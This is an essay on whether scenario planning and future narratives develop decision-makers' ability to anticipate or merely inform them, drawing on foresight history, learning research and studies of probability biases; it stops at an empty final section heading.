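# Do future narratives develop decision-makers' ability to anticipate, or only inform them?

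## What separates informing a decision-maker from developing an ability to anticipate?

A future narrative is a written, spoken or acted story of how events might unfold from the present. Governments, armed forces and companies use them to prepare officials and executives for decisions with consequences years away. A scenario is one of a set of future narratives designed to differ from one another, usually without probabilities. In scenario planning, a group builds or studies several scenarios and tests its decisions against them.

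Advocates of future narratives usually promise more than a good briefing. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, credit scenario planning with updating decision-makers' mental models (the pictures of the world they reason from) and helping them identify a wider range of opportunities and threats. Critics answer that an executive with a better picture of the oil market has learned something about oil. Much of the disagreement about future narratives is over the separate question of whether that executive can now form a better picture of another market without someone presenting it.

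### The formats, from reading to role-play

Exercises differ in how much participants have to do. In the most passive, an official reads or watches a presentation of a finished narrative, whose author has already decided which uncertainties matter, what causes what, and where the story stops. In a more active exercise, a group discusses the finished narrative and works out, often with a facilitator, what it would mean for its own plans. In a scenario-building workshop, participants also do the author's work by listing the forces acting on their organisation, separating what is nearly settled from what is open, and writing several contrasting stories. In a tabletop exercise, they play roles and make decisions as a scripted or partly scripted crisis unfolds.

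Written scenarios often provide material for games. *How Nuclear War Might Start* sketches possible conflicts in the early 21st century. The American research organisation RAND wrote it after the Pentagon's Director of Net Assessment asked for scenarios to broaden official games. Players in such games make their own moves, but in a world that someone else imagined.

Hughes's review of the scenario literature separates exercises whose content leads directly to action from those valued mainly for the learning along the way. Organisations can buy content from consultants more easily than they can buy learning. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of 24 major Australian companies, many of which treated climate scenarios as a formality in their disclosures, and warn that companies which leave the work to outsiders may lose the chance to learn from it.

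Building scenarios oneself does not guarantee an ability to anticipate either. In 2006 the leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected three scenarios written by a team from outside the leadership, then built their own, which reinforced the assumptions they had started with. Chermack and colleagues report that one idea from the rejected set, the centre as an "integrator" of commercial and international partners, did catch on later. Their source is a study led by someone who had worked inside NASA for three decades. The study tracked how ideas moved through the organisation but did not measure the leaders' abilities.

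### Where the practice came from

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, began using scenarios as a planning tool in the 1950s. No country had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so planners had no experience to study. Kahn laid out alternative paths to such a war and, according to Millett (2014) in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many different outcomes. Kahn regarded scenarios as aids to thinking. Aligica's *Uncertainty, Human Action, and Scenarios* lists functions he had in mind, including calling attention to a larger range of possibilities and supplying artificial "case histories" where real ones are scarce. Writing a scenario also forces the analyst to deal with details that abstract reasoning lets one skip. A general who only reads the scenario misses this benefit because the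 analyst has already worked out the details.

In France, the philosopher Gaston Berger focused more directly on the person. He saw foresight (*la prospective*) as an attitude first and a method second. He described it, in words quoted in Futuribles' *Qu’est ce que la prospective ?*, as seeing far, seeing broadly, analysing deeply, taking risks and thinking of humanity. IWEPS's *Qu’entend-on par « attitude prospective » ?* gives his reason for looking far ahead, which is that a car going faster and faster at night on an unknown road needs headlights that reach further and further. In 1960 he wrote that to take this attitude is to prepare oneself to act, in a passage reproduced in WFSF's *Pourquoi faire de la prospective* (2020). From 1959 the head of the national planning commission saw foresight as a way to consider several possible futures instead of a single forecast, according to Millénaire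 3, and at the end of the 1960s the regional planning agency DATAR developed a formal scenario method. Godet (2010), in *Future memories*, describes an attitude with two sides, mastering the change one expects and bringing about the change one wants. All this is closer to a capacity than most of Kahn's list, though a person can be disposed to look far ahead and still do it badly.

Pierre Wack, an economist who ran the scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell from 1971 to 1981, formed his aim in response to a failure. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes how his team first showed top management four competent, internally consistent scenarios, from which the managers could draw no strategic conclusion. In September 1972 the team returned with six. Three explored a coming disruption of the oil supply. The other three assumed that energy would somehow be sufficient, and the team included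 them to make that assumption look absurd. One of these required what the planners called three miracles: huge discoveries in every oil province at once, producing countries happy to deplete their reserves for the consumer's benefit, and no war, accident or peak in demand to strain a system without spare capacity.

The audiences were appreciative, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard. Wack concluded that the aim should be to change each manager's "microcosm", his word for the mental model in which a manager weighs alternatives, rather than to produce a good document. Managers would have to rebuild these models themselves. The magazine strategy+business reports that he considered the ability to see ahead as important as the ability to get things done, and much harder to come by.

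Shell's story is the field's best-known success, and it shows why success stories are weak evidence that scenarios develop an ability to anticipate. The oil embargo of October 1973 arrived while the planners were still making their case, and Wack writes that it turned the remaining doubters into believers. The embargo would have changed minds at Shell even without scenarios. A better hint of a general ability to anticipate came in 1981, when Shell sold its excess oil before a glut while other companies were stockpiling after the outbreak of the Iran–Iraq war. But the problem was again the price of oil, and Shell still had its scenario planners.

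### Two results that are easy to confuse

Informing a decision-maker means changing what that person believes or prefers about the futures in the narrative. Developing an ability to anticipate means building a lasting capacity to generate, weigh and act on possible futures in problems nobody has briefed them on. Informing can be more valuable. For example, a port authority with one serious weakness may gain more from an accurate warning about it than from a year of foresight training. But an exercise can do one without the other, and showing each requires different evidence.

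Researchers do not agree on what to call the capacity to anticipate or how to measure it. Ahvenharju (2022), in *Futures Consciousness as a Human Anticipatory Capacity*, lists ten names for it or for closely related capacities, including futures literacy, Riel Miller's term for the ability to notice and vary the assumptions one makes when imagining the future. She describes a general capacity that persists over time and across work, education, family life and global issues. Her Futures Consciousness Scale relies on self-reports. In the anticipatory thinking assessment, a test she reviews, people generate possible futures, and coders score the answers for uniqueness, specificity, remoteness and diversity. This comes closer than self-reports to measuring the ability to anticipate, but it leaves out how people weigh those futures and act on them.

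### Three tests, and one official who takes them

In an invented case, a transport official reads a story in which a storm closes her country's largest container port for six weeks. She moves money from widening the port's access road to a rail link with a second port. Four months later, somebody asks her to plan for an illness that keeps a third of the country's train drivers at home.

**Transfer to a new problem.** Transfer is the use of something learned in one exercise on a different problem. Educational psychologists call it near transfer when the new task closely resembles the old one and far transfer when it does not. A question about a blocked rail tunnel would be fairly near to the port story, and one about the missing drivers would be further away. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) argues that a century of dispute over far transfer made little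 progress because researchers failed to specify how the two situations differed. It identifies nine relevant dimensions and rejects the idea of a single effect size. An organiser who claims that a skill transfers should therefore specify both the exercise in which it was learned and the new problem to which it applies.

The official passes if she can sketch several courses the illness might take, work out which services would fail first in each, choose early signs that would distinguish them, and say what she would do now. If she recommends another rail link, she has reused the answer from the port story without its reasoning. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes negative transfer, in which earlier experience makes later performance worse, and a memorable story about infrastructure might have that effect when the problem is about staff.

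A blank response would be harder to interpret. *Transfer*, a review of the subject for biology teachers, notes that students often learn material but do not realise that it applies in a new context. A hint would help to distinguish this from a failure to learn the material. If the official reasons well once reminded of the port exercise, she learned something but does not use it unprompted, as she would have to in her job.

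**Persistence after weeks or months.** Four months is a fair delay, because performance on the day is a poor guide. In *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, Schmidt and Bjork (1992) argue that training should improve long-term performance and transfer to altered contexts, and they dispute the common assumption that whatever speeds improvement during practice will do both. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed the evidence in *Learning Versus Performance* and found that performance during instruction is often an unreliable index of learning. Their evidence concerns learning in general, not scenario workshops, but a questionnaire at the end of a workshop has the same weakness. It also matters what persists. The rail link may stay in the budget for ten years out of inertia, and the official may remember the storm for just as long, but neither would show that she can think through the shortage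 of drivers.

**Performance without the narrative or the facilitator.** During an exercise, much of the thinking comes from outside the participant. The story supplies the causes, the facilitator asks what else could happen, and a colleague mentions the second port. Ghodsian, Bjork and Benjamin (1997) caution that even seemingly objective tests during training can reflect factors that will have no influence later. The participant's own impression is not much more reliable. Bjork and Yan (2016) explain that how easily people take something in is often a poor sign of whether they will retain and transfer it, and a well-told story is very easy to take in. So the official should face the drivers' illness with no scenario, list of prompts or facilitator. She may keep her usual data and staff, because the aim is to remove only the supports that the exercise provided. If she does well only with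 a facilitator in the room, facilitation is a useful service that her ministry will have to keep paying for.

### A changed opinion, a better decision, a new ability

Suppose the official put the chance of a long port closure at 3 percent a year before reading the story and at 20 percent afterwards. Asking her for an estimate before and after is enough to show that her opinion changed, but whether it improved depends on the real chance of a closure. If that is about 2 percent, her first estimate was closer, and she may now be overspending on the rail link.

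Judging the decision requires a standard that does not come from the narrative. Assessors who do not know which officials read the story could compare the road and the rail link across a range of conditions, including many years in which the port stays open. Waiting to see what happens is a weak substitute, because a closure next spring would make even a reckless investment look wise, while ten years without a closure would not prove that a sensible precaution was a mistake.

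Making a clearly better investment doesn't necessarily show that a decision-maker has become better at anticipating, because a good tip can improve one decision without teaching her how to find the next good investment. An official may also become much better at thinking through possible futures, review her existing plan, and rightly leave it unchanged. A study that counted changed decisions would record that exercise as a failure.

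### What a before-and-after study can show

Researchers often evaluate training with a pretest-posttest design, measuring the same people before and after. With only one group, the design can show that scores changed but not why. *Changes in research competency of public health personnel*, a study of a training programme in Thailand, lists the usual rival explanations. Something else may have happened between the tests, which researchers call history (the 1973 embargo is an example). People may have developed anyway (maturation). They may have learned something from taking the first test. And people chosen for unusually low scores tend to score nearer the average next time, with or without training (regression to the mean).

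These problems are acute with decision-makers. *Evaluating the effectiveness of a digital education programme for Swedish municipal politicians* acknowledges that its participants continuously learn from staff, managers and the relatives of people in care as part of their role, so the programme may not account for all of their gains in self-rated knowledge.

A comparison group supplies an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Say that officials average 50 points out of 100 on a test of unfamiliar planning problems before an exercise and 60 points after it, while similar officials who did not take part go from 50 to 57 over the same months. The estimated effect of the exercise is then

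(60 − 50) − (57 − 50) = 3 points,

and not ten. The subtraction is only as good as the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed alike. People who volunteer for a foresight workshop may already be reading more about the future than their colleagues. Random assignment leaves such differences to chance, and with enough participants they tend to even out.

The Swedish study also describes a four-group design that isolates the effect of the pretest. Two groups take the pretest and two skip it. One group in each pair then goes through the programme, and all four take the posttest. Among people who did not go through the programme, any gap in posttest results between those who took the pretest and those who skipped it reflects the pretest alone. Among people who skipped the pretest, any gap between participants and non-participants reflects the programme alone.

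Few organisers of exercises for senior people could fill four groups. The Thai researchers could not arrange even one comparison group, because no organisation would release extra staff for it, the three sites had only 14, 18 and 12 eligible people, and colleagues who shared offices would have passed on what they learned. A ministry running a two-day exercise for its directors faces much the same obstacles.

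Where a comparison is possible, the meaning of the result depends on what the other group does. If the other officials stay at their desks, the readers' gain could come from the story or from spending a day thinking about ports. If the other officials spend that day on a factual briefing about the same port, a difference in favour of the readers suggests that the narrative helped. It suggests a better ability to anticipate only if it shows up months later, on a problem such as the missing train drivers.

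## Why do critics doubt that being shown futures builds anticipatory capacity?

According to Air University, which educates officers of the US Air Force, tabletop exercises let participants "learn how to think versus what to think". Critics doubt this for several separate reasons, so rebutting one does not answer the others. People may absorb a story about the future without examining the assumptions behind their own expectations. One exercise may offer too little practice to build a skill. Old beliefs may be too firm for new stories to change. One forecaster with some fifty years in the field never saw scenario exercises achieve much.

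### Assumptions that a finished story leaves alone

Nobody can picture a future without assuming something. *Transforming the Future* (Miller, 2018) calls these starting points anticipatory assumptions. They include both the kind of future a person has in mind and the method of thinking about it, and most people never notice them. For example, parents who watch a baby crawl take for granted that it will walk, because they know the story of growing up. In early 2014 UNESCO, where Miller led the work on futures literacy, held a workshop in Freetown, Sierra Leone, on how young people there would become adults in the future. The participants began with the same story and were startled to discover that dropping it let them notice more in the present. They also challenged the words "youth" and "adult", which they felt hid more than they showed about people's actual roles in their community after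 the civil war.

Reading a finished narrative gives little practice in futures literacy, because the author has already chosen the assumptions. The transport official who read about the closed port may believe that trade always returns to its old level after a disruption. If the author shares that belief, the story will give her no reason to question it, and she will bring it to her next problem.

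Miller's alternative is the Futures Literacy Laboratory, a workshop that usually lasted a day or two in the UNESCO project. Its stages are reveal, reframe and rethink.

In the reveal stage, small groups describe the future of a subject that matters to them, first as they expect it to be in a particular year and then as they hope it will be. In many laboratories, each person silently notes three or four points before sharing them. The facilitator then moves the discussion from events to the systems, the people and finally the metaphors behind them. Facilitators steer groups away from catastrophes and long chains of cause and effect, because arguments about these distract people from their assumptions. By the end, participants should have noticed that their predictions assumed everything else would stay the same, and that their hopes rested on assumptions too.

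Reframing is harder because participants have to describe daily life in a world built on unfamiliar assumptions, such as one where schools have become marginal but learning is central to everything. They cannot extend present trends, and they also lose their usual reasons for thinking about the future, since nobody is asking them to plan or prepare for this world.

In the rethink stage, participants compare the two pictures of the future and ask new questions about the original subject. Some realise that they had imagined their country's future as a copy of rich countries' industrial past, and that this had narrowed what they paid attention to in the present. Someone who only reads a narrative cannot make this comparison, because she never wrote down her own expectations or built a future on different assumptions.

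However, Miller's laboratories also showed people a future. For much of the project, the reframing stage used a ready-made scenario called the Learning Intensive Society, which organisers adapted to each place. Miller calls it a serious disadvantage that the scenario wasn't rooted in the participants' own community. So critics have to accept that a supplied future can be useful, and object instead that participants need to do something with it, which they usually aren't asked to do in a briefing.

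Defenders can go further and argue that a good author can reveal some of the reader's assumptions. In his scenario of three miracles, Wack wrote out Shell's own assumption about oil and made it look absurd. Similarly, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review recommends scenarios that challenge the "ghost scenario", the future managers already assume. This works only if the author knows what readers assume. It may also teach them that one assumption was wrong without teaching them how to find others.

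Another objection is that nobody can tell who is futures literate. Karlsen (2021), in *Futures literacy in the loop*, points out that the concept has no indicators or scale, and argues that most foresight exercises may develop the ability, not just the laboratories. Miller allows that other methods can detect people's assumptions, but the lack of a scale is a serious problem for a theory under which most decision-makers are futures illiterate. The evidence from more than 30 laboratories is what Miller calls "proof of concept". It suggests that people can identify and change their assumptions during a facilitated workshop, but doesn't show whether they can do so alone four months later. Miller also says that futures literacy is not about accurate prediction, so an official could become very good at varying her assumptions and still be poor at judging which futures deserve money.

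### Too little practice, and almost no feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein conclude that people should trust an expert's intuition only if the field contains regularities a person could learn and the expert has had prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasters do not, because the events they forecast are nearly unpredictable and the results arrive years later.

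Kahneman and Klein's argument that intuitive skill depends on practice and feedback also applies to scenario workshops, although they were not writing about them. A two-day exercise about the 2040s gives each participant one attempt, and most will have changed jobs or retired before the real outcome is known.

Even when outcomes do arrive, a few of them teach very little. Suppose an official gives each of ten unrelated events a 10 percent chance of happening, when the true chance is 20 percent. The probability that no more than one of them happens is

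0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.38.

So more than a third of the time her record would look about right, although she had underestimated every risk by half.

Organisations often fail to collect even the feedback available to them. Abdullah, Tang and colleagues, a team of doctoral students and an instructor at Tamkang University in Taiwan, worked on scenarios for higher education in 2050. An interviewee told them about a similar project at the university in 2015. Managers, deans and professors had taken part, but the interviewee thought it was ineffective because it had no mechanism for feedback or review.

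The best reply is that Kahneman and Klein were discussing intuition, whereas much of anticipation can be deliberate. A person can learn in an afternoon to list several causes of a problem, work out where each could lead and choose early warning signs. A facilitator can check right away whether the person has missed an obvious cause. Organisers can also have participants practise on historical cases, whose outcomes are known, or on questions that will be settled within months, as forecasting training does. The argument from practice is therefore much stronger against the idea that one exercise sharpens a leader's instincts than against the idea that it teaches a procedure. But someone who knows the procedure may still use it badly, and improving probably takes repetition.

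### Old beliefs that have to loosen first

Burt and Nair think scenario planning can produce foresight, but they dispute the usual explanation that managers learn more about possible futures. In *Rigidities of imagination in scenario planning*, they note that people build scenarios out of past experience, and that experience can teach the wrong lessons. A company that succeeds with one strategy keeps refining it and may never develop a better one. Managers at a firm that makes oil pumps may credit themselves for high profits when oil is expensive and blame the market when oil is cheap. People also tend to learn too little from distant times, distant places and failures.

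Managers who bring such lessons to a workshop may write them into the scenarios, and then feel more confident because the scenarios match their views. Something like this seems to have happened when the leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center replaced an outside team's scenarios with their own. According to earlier research cited by Burt and Nair, scenario planning can narrow people's mental models and leave an organisation more prone to surprise.

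Their remedy is unlearning, by which they mean relaxing a deeply held assumption without forgetting it. They followed a leading Scotch whisky manufacturer through its scenario exercises for 24 months, recording what people did and how they reflected on it. They concluded that foresight came more from letting go of assumptions than from adding knowledge. If they are right, another story will do little for a manager whose old assumptions still control how she reads it.

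The whisky study is also evidence against dismissing scenario exercises altogether, since the unlearning took place during one. But it followed a single company with no comparison group, so it cannot show that letting go of an assumption made anyone better at anticipating. Some old assumptions are also right, so a distiller who stops believing that demand for aged whisky will last might be giving up either a prejudice or sound knowledge.

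It is also unclear how unlearning differs from learning. Burt and Nair quote a definition of learning as "the detection and correction of errors", which seems to include giving up a false belief. Either way, to find out whether a workshop worked, an organiser should check whether participants still rely on the mistaken assumption. A quiz about the scenarios would not reveal this.

### Fifty years without a breakthrough

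In a 2009 symposium in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, Graham Molitor wrote that he could not recall a scenario exercise that had been worth the time and effort. He had worked with major companies, business groups and government offices, where practical-minded senior managers tended to regard scenarios as "paper bluster". Hayward and Morrow (2009), in *An Integral Approach to Scenarios*, quote his view that most scenarios merely reinforce what participants "already basically knew". He also thought that scenarios could be no better than the knowledge people put into them, so he preferred a dialogue among experts to one among fools.

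Molitor's verdict carries some weight because he would probably have noticed important breakthroughs during his long career. His experience is weaker evidence about whether participants learned anything. If a manager used what she had learned in a scenario workshop to handle an unrelated problem three years later, a visiting forecaster would probably never hear about it. Molitor allowed for exceptions and accepted that strategic conversations could help people learn as well as solve problems.

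Several replies conceded a good deal. Hayward and Morrow did not dispute much of his description of scenarios. Serra welcomed the criticism of the field's real impact as a reality check, but objected to what he considered misleading inaccuracies. Wilkinson (2009), in *Scenarios Practices*, pointed to data suggesting that scenario use had increased significantly since 2001. This shows that people wanted scenarios, but clients can keep buying an exercise because they enjoy it, even if they learn nothing from it.

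Others argued that Molitor was looking for the wrong benefit, and Abdullah and colleagues review several of their answers. Fabrice Roubelat thought scenarios were worth doing if organisers built learning through action into the process rather than leaving it until late. Robert Burke valued them for deeper conversations about the worlds people want to create. Marcus Barber thought they could help leaders "discover doubt" in their assumptions. These are reasonable aims, but if learning is the main benefit, defenders of scenarios need to show that people learned.

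Kai-jie Tang, one of the Tamkang students, distinguishes the practical value of an exercise from its entertainment value and from any long-term change in people and organisations. In Tang's experience, workshops often only entertain: participants enjoy the surprises, but find the results unremarkable a few days later. Tang became more optimistic after the 2050 project, but still thinks Molitor's criticism will stand until someone collects evidence of long-term effects. Molitor ended the symposium with the advice "If it works, use it", which doesn't explain how to tell whether it works.

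### What Wack and de Geus thought managers could learn

Pierre Wack would have agreed with much of this criticism, because his own first scenarios at Shell had led managers to no strategic conclusion. He called the work of changing their mental models "the gentle art of reperceiving". If a manager stops seeing oil producers as suppliers who will pump whatever customers want, and starts seeing them as governments with their own reasons to limit output, she can work out consequences that no planner wrote down. This is the best reason to think that informing people can also improve how they anticipate, although her new model only covers oil.

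In *Planning as Learning* (1988), Arie de Geus, who headed planning at Shell in the 1980s, argued that the real purpose of planning is to change the mental models that managers share, and that learning faster than competitors may be a company's only lasting advantage. In 1985 oil cost about $28 a barrel, and his planners wanted managers to think about a price of $15. The managers first demanded to know when the price would fall, how far, and for how long. The planners could not say, so they wrote a case set in April 1986, with oil at $16, and asked the managers what their governments, their competitors, and they themselves would do. The actual price fell to $17 in February 1986 and $10 in April.

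This exercise avoided some of the weaknesses critics complain about, because managers had to make decisions instead of just appreciating a story, and they received feedback within about a year. In *Beyond the Crises*, Wilkinson makes a related distinction between "learning about the future" and "learning with the future". The second means using even frightening futures to question short-sighted explanations of present turmoil. The Shell case still doesn't show that the managers gained a general ability to anticipate, because the fall in the oil price was the event the planners had described.

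### Not every exercise is meant to build a capacity

Some organisers never promise to develop anyone's abilities. Ministers rely on specialists for epidemiology and tax law, and they can rely on a foresight team as well. They may then need only to understand a particular danger well enough to act on it, as residents do when they receive a hurricane warning. Training ministers to anticipate for themselves would take up their time, and they may leave office within a year or two.

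Muiderman (2022), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures*, distinguishes four approaches to anticipation, which have different aims:

- **Probable futures:** planners assess what is likely to happen so that they can plan strategically and reduce risk.
- **Plausible futures:** participants explore a range of possibilities to become better prepared for uncertainty.
- **Pluralistic futures:** people with different views of the world imagine alternatives together and mobilise society to create them.
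- **Performative futures:** researchers examine how images of the future affect politics in the present.

Preparing people for uncertainty comes closest to building the ability to anticipate. The other approaches might also make participants better at this, but they can succeed without doing so. A cost-benefit analysis of a flood barrier succeeds if the city builds a suitable barrier, and a citizens' workshop may succeed by winning support for a new transport plan.

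In practice, organisers often mix these approaches. Muiderman studied anticipation in West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America, and found that the resulting policies tended to be technocratic and focused on prediction, even when the process had treated the future as uncertain and contested. Policymakers often fitted participants' visions into existing policy frameworks without questioning the frameworks. Participants may learn to question their assumptions and then return to an institution that ignores them, so unchanged policy is poor evidence that the exercise taught them nothing.

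Informing people is not easy either. Lempert, Hallsworth and colleagues warn in *Looking back on looking forward*, a review for the European Environment Agency, that even well-crafted scenarios can fail to influence policy if their content is irrelevant to their audience.

### Observations that would help settle the dispute

More theory alone will not decide between these positions. In *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, Spaniol and Rowland (2017) describe how scholars spent more than a decade criticizing scenario planning for its lack of theory and then adding more. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) defend controlled experiments instead, and ran three of their own. To test the arguments about capacity, researchers would also need to follow participants for months and give them unfamiliar problems.

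| Argument | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A supplied future leaves people's assumptions alone | Months later, readers approach a new problem with the same unexamined assumptions, while laboratory participants notice and vary theirs | Readers notice and vary their assumptions just as well, without prompting |
| Skill needs practice and feedback | One exercise has no lasting effect, but repeated exercises with feedback do | One exercise without feedback produces a lasting improvement on new problems |
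| People must unlearn first | Only participants who let go of a mistaken assumption become better at anticipating | Participants who keep their old assumptions improve just as much |
| Scenario exercises are not worth the effort | Comparable organisations make equally good decisions with and without them | Independent assessors find better decisions or useful ideas that participants did not already have |
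| Changed perceptions make managers better at anticipating | Managers draw sound conclusions that the planners never gave them, including in other fields | Managers only repeat the scenario's conclusions, or do well only on its subject |
| Informing is enough | Briefed officials with a foresight team handle new problems as well as trained officials do | Briefed officials handle the expected problem well but miss others that trained officials notice |

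Researchers could test Miller's argument against the argument from practice by giving one group of officials a single Futures Literacy Laboratory and another group months of short forecasting questions with prompt feedback but no discussion of assumptions. If the forecasting group later imagined a wider range of futures for an unfamiliar problem, that would be hard to reconcile with Miller's theory. If the laboratory group was better at both imagining those futures and judging which ones mattered, the case for long practice would look much weaker.

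## What does a vivid future narrative do to people's probabilities?

A future narrative can leave people with worse beliefs than they had before, though critics who say that such narratives only inform people usually assume that the information helps. In the invented port case, the transport official raised her estimate of the annual probability of a long closure from 3 to 20 percent after reading about one. If the story told her nothing new about storms or ports, the increase came from the storytelling. Psychologists have studied this kind of effect since the 1970s.

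### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory then considered it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although neither group had been given any evidence about the election.

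In another experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had previously been champion. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious match after the regular season. But the two groups predicted similar win-loss records, so imagining a future does not change every judgement about it.

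Earlier researchers had found that people consider an event likelier after explaining how it might happen, perhaps because they create causal links. Carroll asked some of the students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, but the explaining made no further difference. He suggested that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it (the availability heuristic). If he is right, an official who only reads a narrative is as exposed to the effect as one who works out the causes in a workshop. Imagining can also influence behaviour. Gregory and colleagues found in 1982 that homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they got the chance.

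### Added detail can make a story more convincing

A story becomes less likely, or at best stays equally likely, with every detail its author adds. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The port cannot be more likely to close because of a storm than to close for any reason, because every closure by storm is also a closure. People who judge the storm and closure together to be more likely than a closure alone commit the conjunction fallacy.

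Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether this happens with forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events in the following year. Some estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and others the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood together.

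Professionals did no better. That July the researchers questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations at 0.47 percent, more than three times as high.

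Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause had already happened than how likely both are to happen. A break in relations would be fairly likely after an invasion of Poland, and that higher figure raises the estimate for the two events together. In another of their experiments, 58 percent of students judged that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, 29 percent made the error, which supports the idea that the link between the events matters.

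They also found that mentioning a cause or motive tends to make an act seem more likely when the cause is plausible but would not have come to mind by itself. Scenario authors look for such causes. An author who finds an unexpected but believable route to a port closure may help readers by revealing it, but may also lead them to overestimate its likelihood.

Stories also favour chains of likely steps. If a plan has seven independent steps and each has a 90 percent chance of success, the whole plan succeeds with probability

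0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

A story in which a plan works sounds convincing because each step is likely, even if the plan as a whole will probably fail. The plan can fail in many ways, and no single one makes as good a story.

In the health survey, the students who chose the combination committed the fallacy, because they saw both statements. The experiments on floods and diplomatic relations do not show which estimates were wrong, because each participant saw only one version of the question. The students who judged the flood alone may have forgotten about earthquakes and guessed too low. If so, the longer story gave the other students a useful reminder. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

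### Support theory and totals above 100 percent

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of why the wording matters. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person can bring to mind for it. When exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is

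P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B.

Describing an event in parts tends to raise its support. Suppose the transport official gives "the port closes" a support of 1 and "the port stays open" a support of 19, so she puts the chance of a closure at 1/20, or 5 percent. Someone then asks her about a closure caused by a storm, a strike, a sunken ship or anything else. The event is the same, but its support might rise to 3, and her estimate to 3/22, or about 14 percent. Her estimate would fall if someone instead described the many ways the port could stay open, but a narrative about a closure describes only the closure in detail.

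With three or more outcomes, the estimates can add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose that traffic at the port will grow, stay level or decline, and that these outcomes have support of 5, 4 and 3. The official judges each outcome separately against "anything else". Because she lumps the other two together and doesn't keep both fully in mind, she gives them less support than the sum of their separate values, which raises her estimate for the outcome she is judging.

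| Outcome | Its support | Support of the other two, listed separately | Support she gives to "anything else" | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| No change | 4 | 8 | 5 | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 |
| Decline | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3/9 ≈ 0.33 |

Her probabilities sum to about 1.28, although exactly one of the outcomes will happen. If she had listed all the alternatives each time, she would have got 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12, which sum to 1.

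The experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed this pattern. People's estimates for two outcomes added up to 100 percent, but their estimates for several outcomes added up to more. The excess was smaller when they estimated how often something happens than when they estimated its probability. Estimates that add up correctly can still be inaccurate. For example, after reading the port story, the official could give a closure 20 percent and an open port 80 percent and be far from the truth.

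### Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost twenty years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divided them into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. The foxes forecast better. Scenario consultants were promising to reduce overconfidence by having clients imagine a wider range of futures. Tetlock tried this on his experts with exercises about the possible break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy.

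Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* describes the Canadian exercise. The experts first answered a simple question about whether the country would break up, and their probabilities added up to 100 percent. Tetlock then divided the possible outcomes into many specific combinations of separatist election successes, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. When the experts gave each combination a probability, the average total rose to 158 percent, and to 209 percent among the foxes.

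Tetlock's explanation, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a review for Econlib, fits support theory well. An expert starts with the vague idea that Canada might fall apart, and soon pictures the Maritime provinces staying with Ontario while Alberta moves closer to the United States. It then becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

The foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors. Specialists can supply believable details for almost any branch, and foxes are willing to take each branch seriously, whereas many hedgehogs scoffed at the odd ones. That willingness normally helps foxes. According to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review named after the book, foxes whose forecasts had failed changed their minds by 59 percent of the amount prescribed by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities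 on new evidence, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs. A story in which Alberta leaves Canada is not evidence that it will, but foxes may have responded to it somewhat as they would to news.

LeCompte also reports that the exercises had a stronger effect when the imagined future involved change. This is a problem for future narratives, most of which are about change, because human forecasters already tended to overestimate the probability of change and underestimate that of the status quo.

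After the exercises, the experts gave higher probabilities to events that did not happen, so their accuracy fell. The evidence for this drop in accuracy, which LeCompte calls limited, is weaker than the evidence for the excessive totals. Because Canada stayed together, any exercise that made a break-up seem likelier would have looked harmful. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point. If a few more had voted yes and the country had then split, the foxes might have looked far-sighted. Their totals would still have been wrong, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to 209 percent.

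### What forcing the total back to 100 percent repairs

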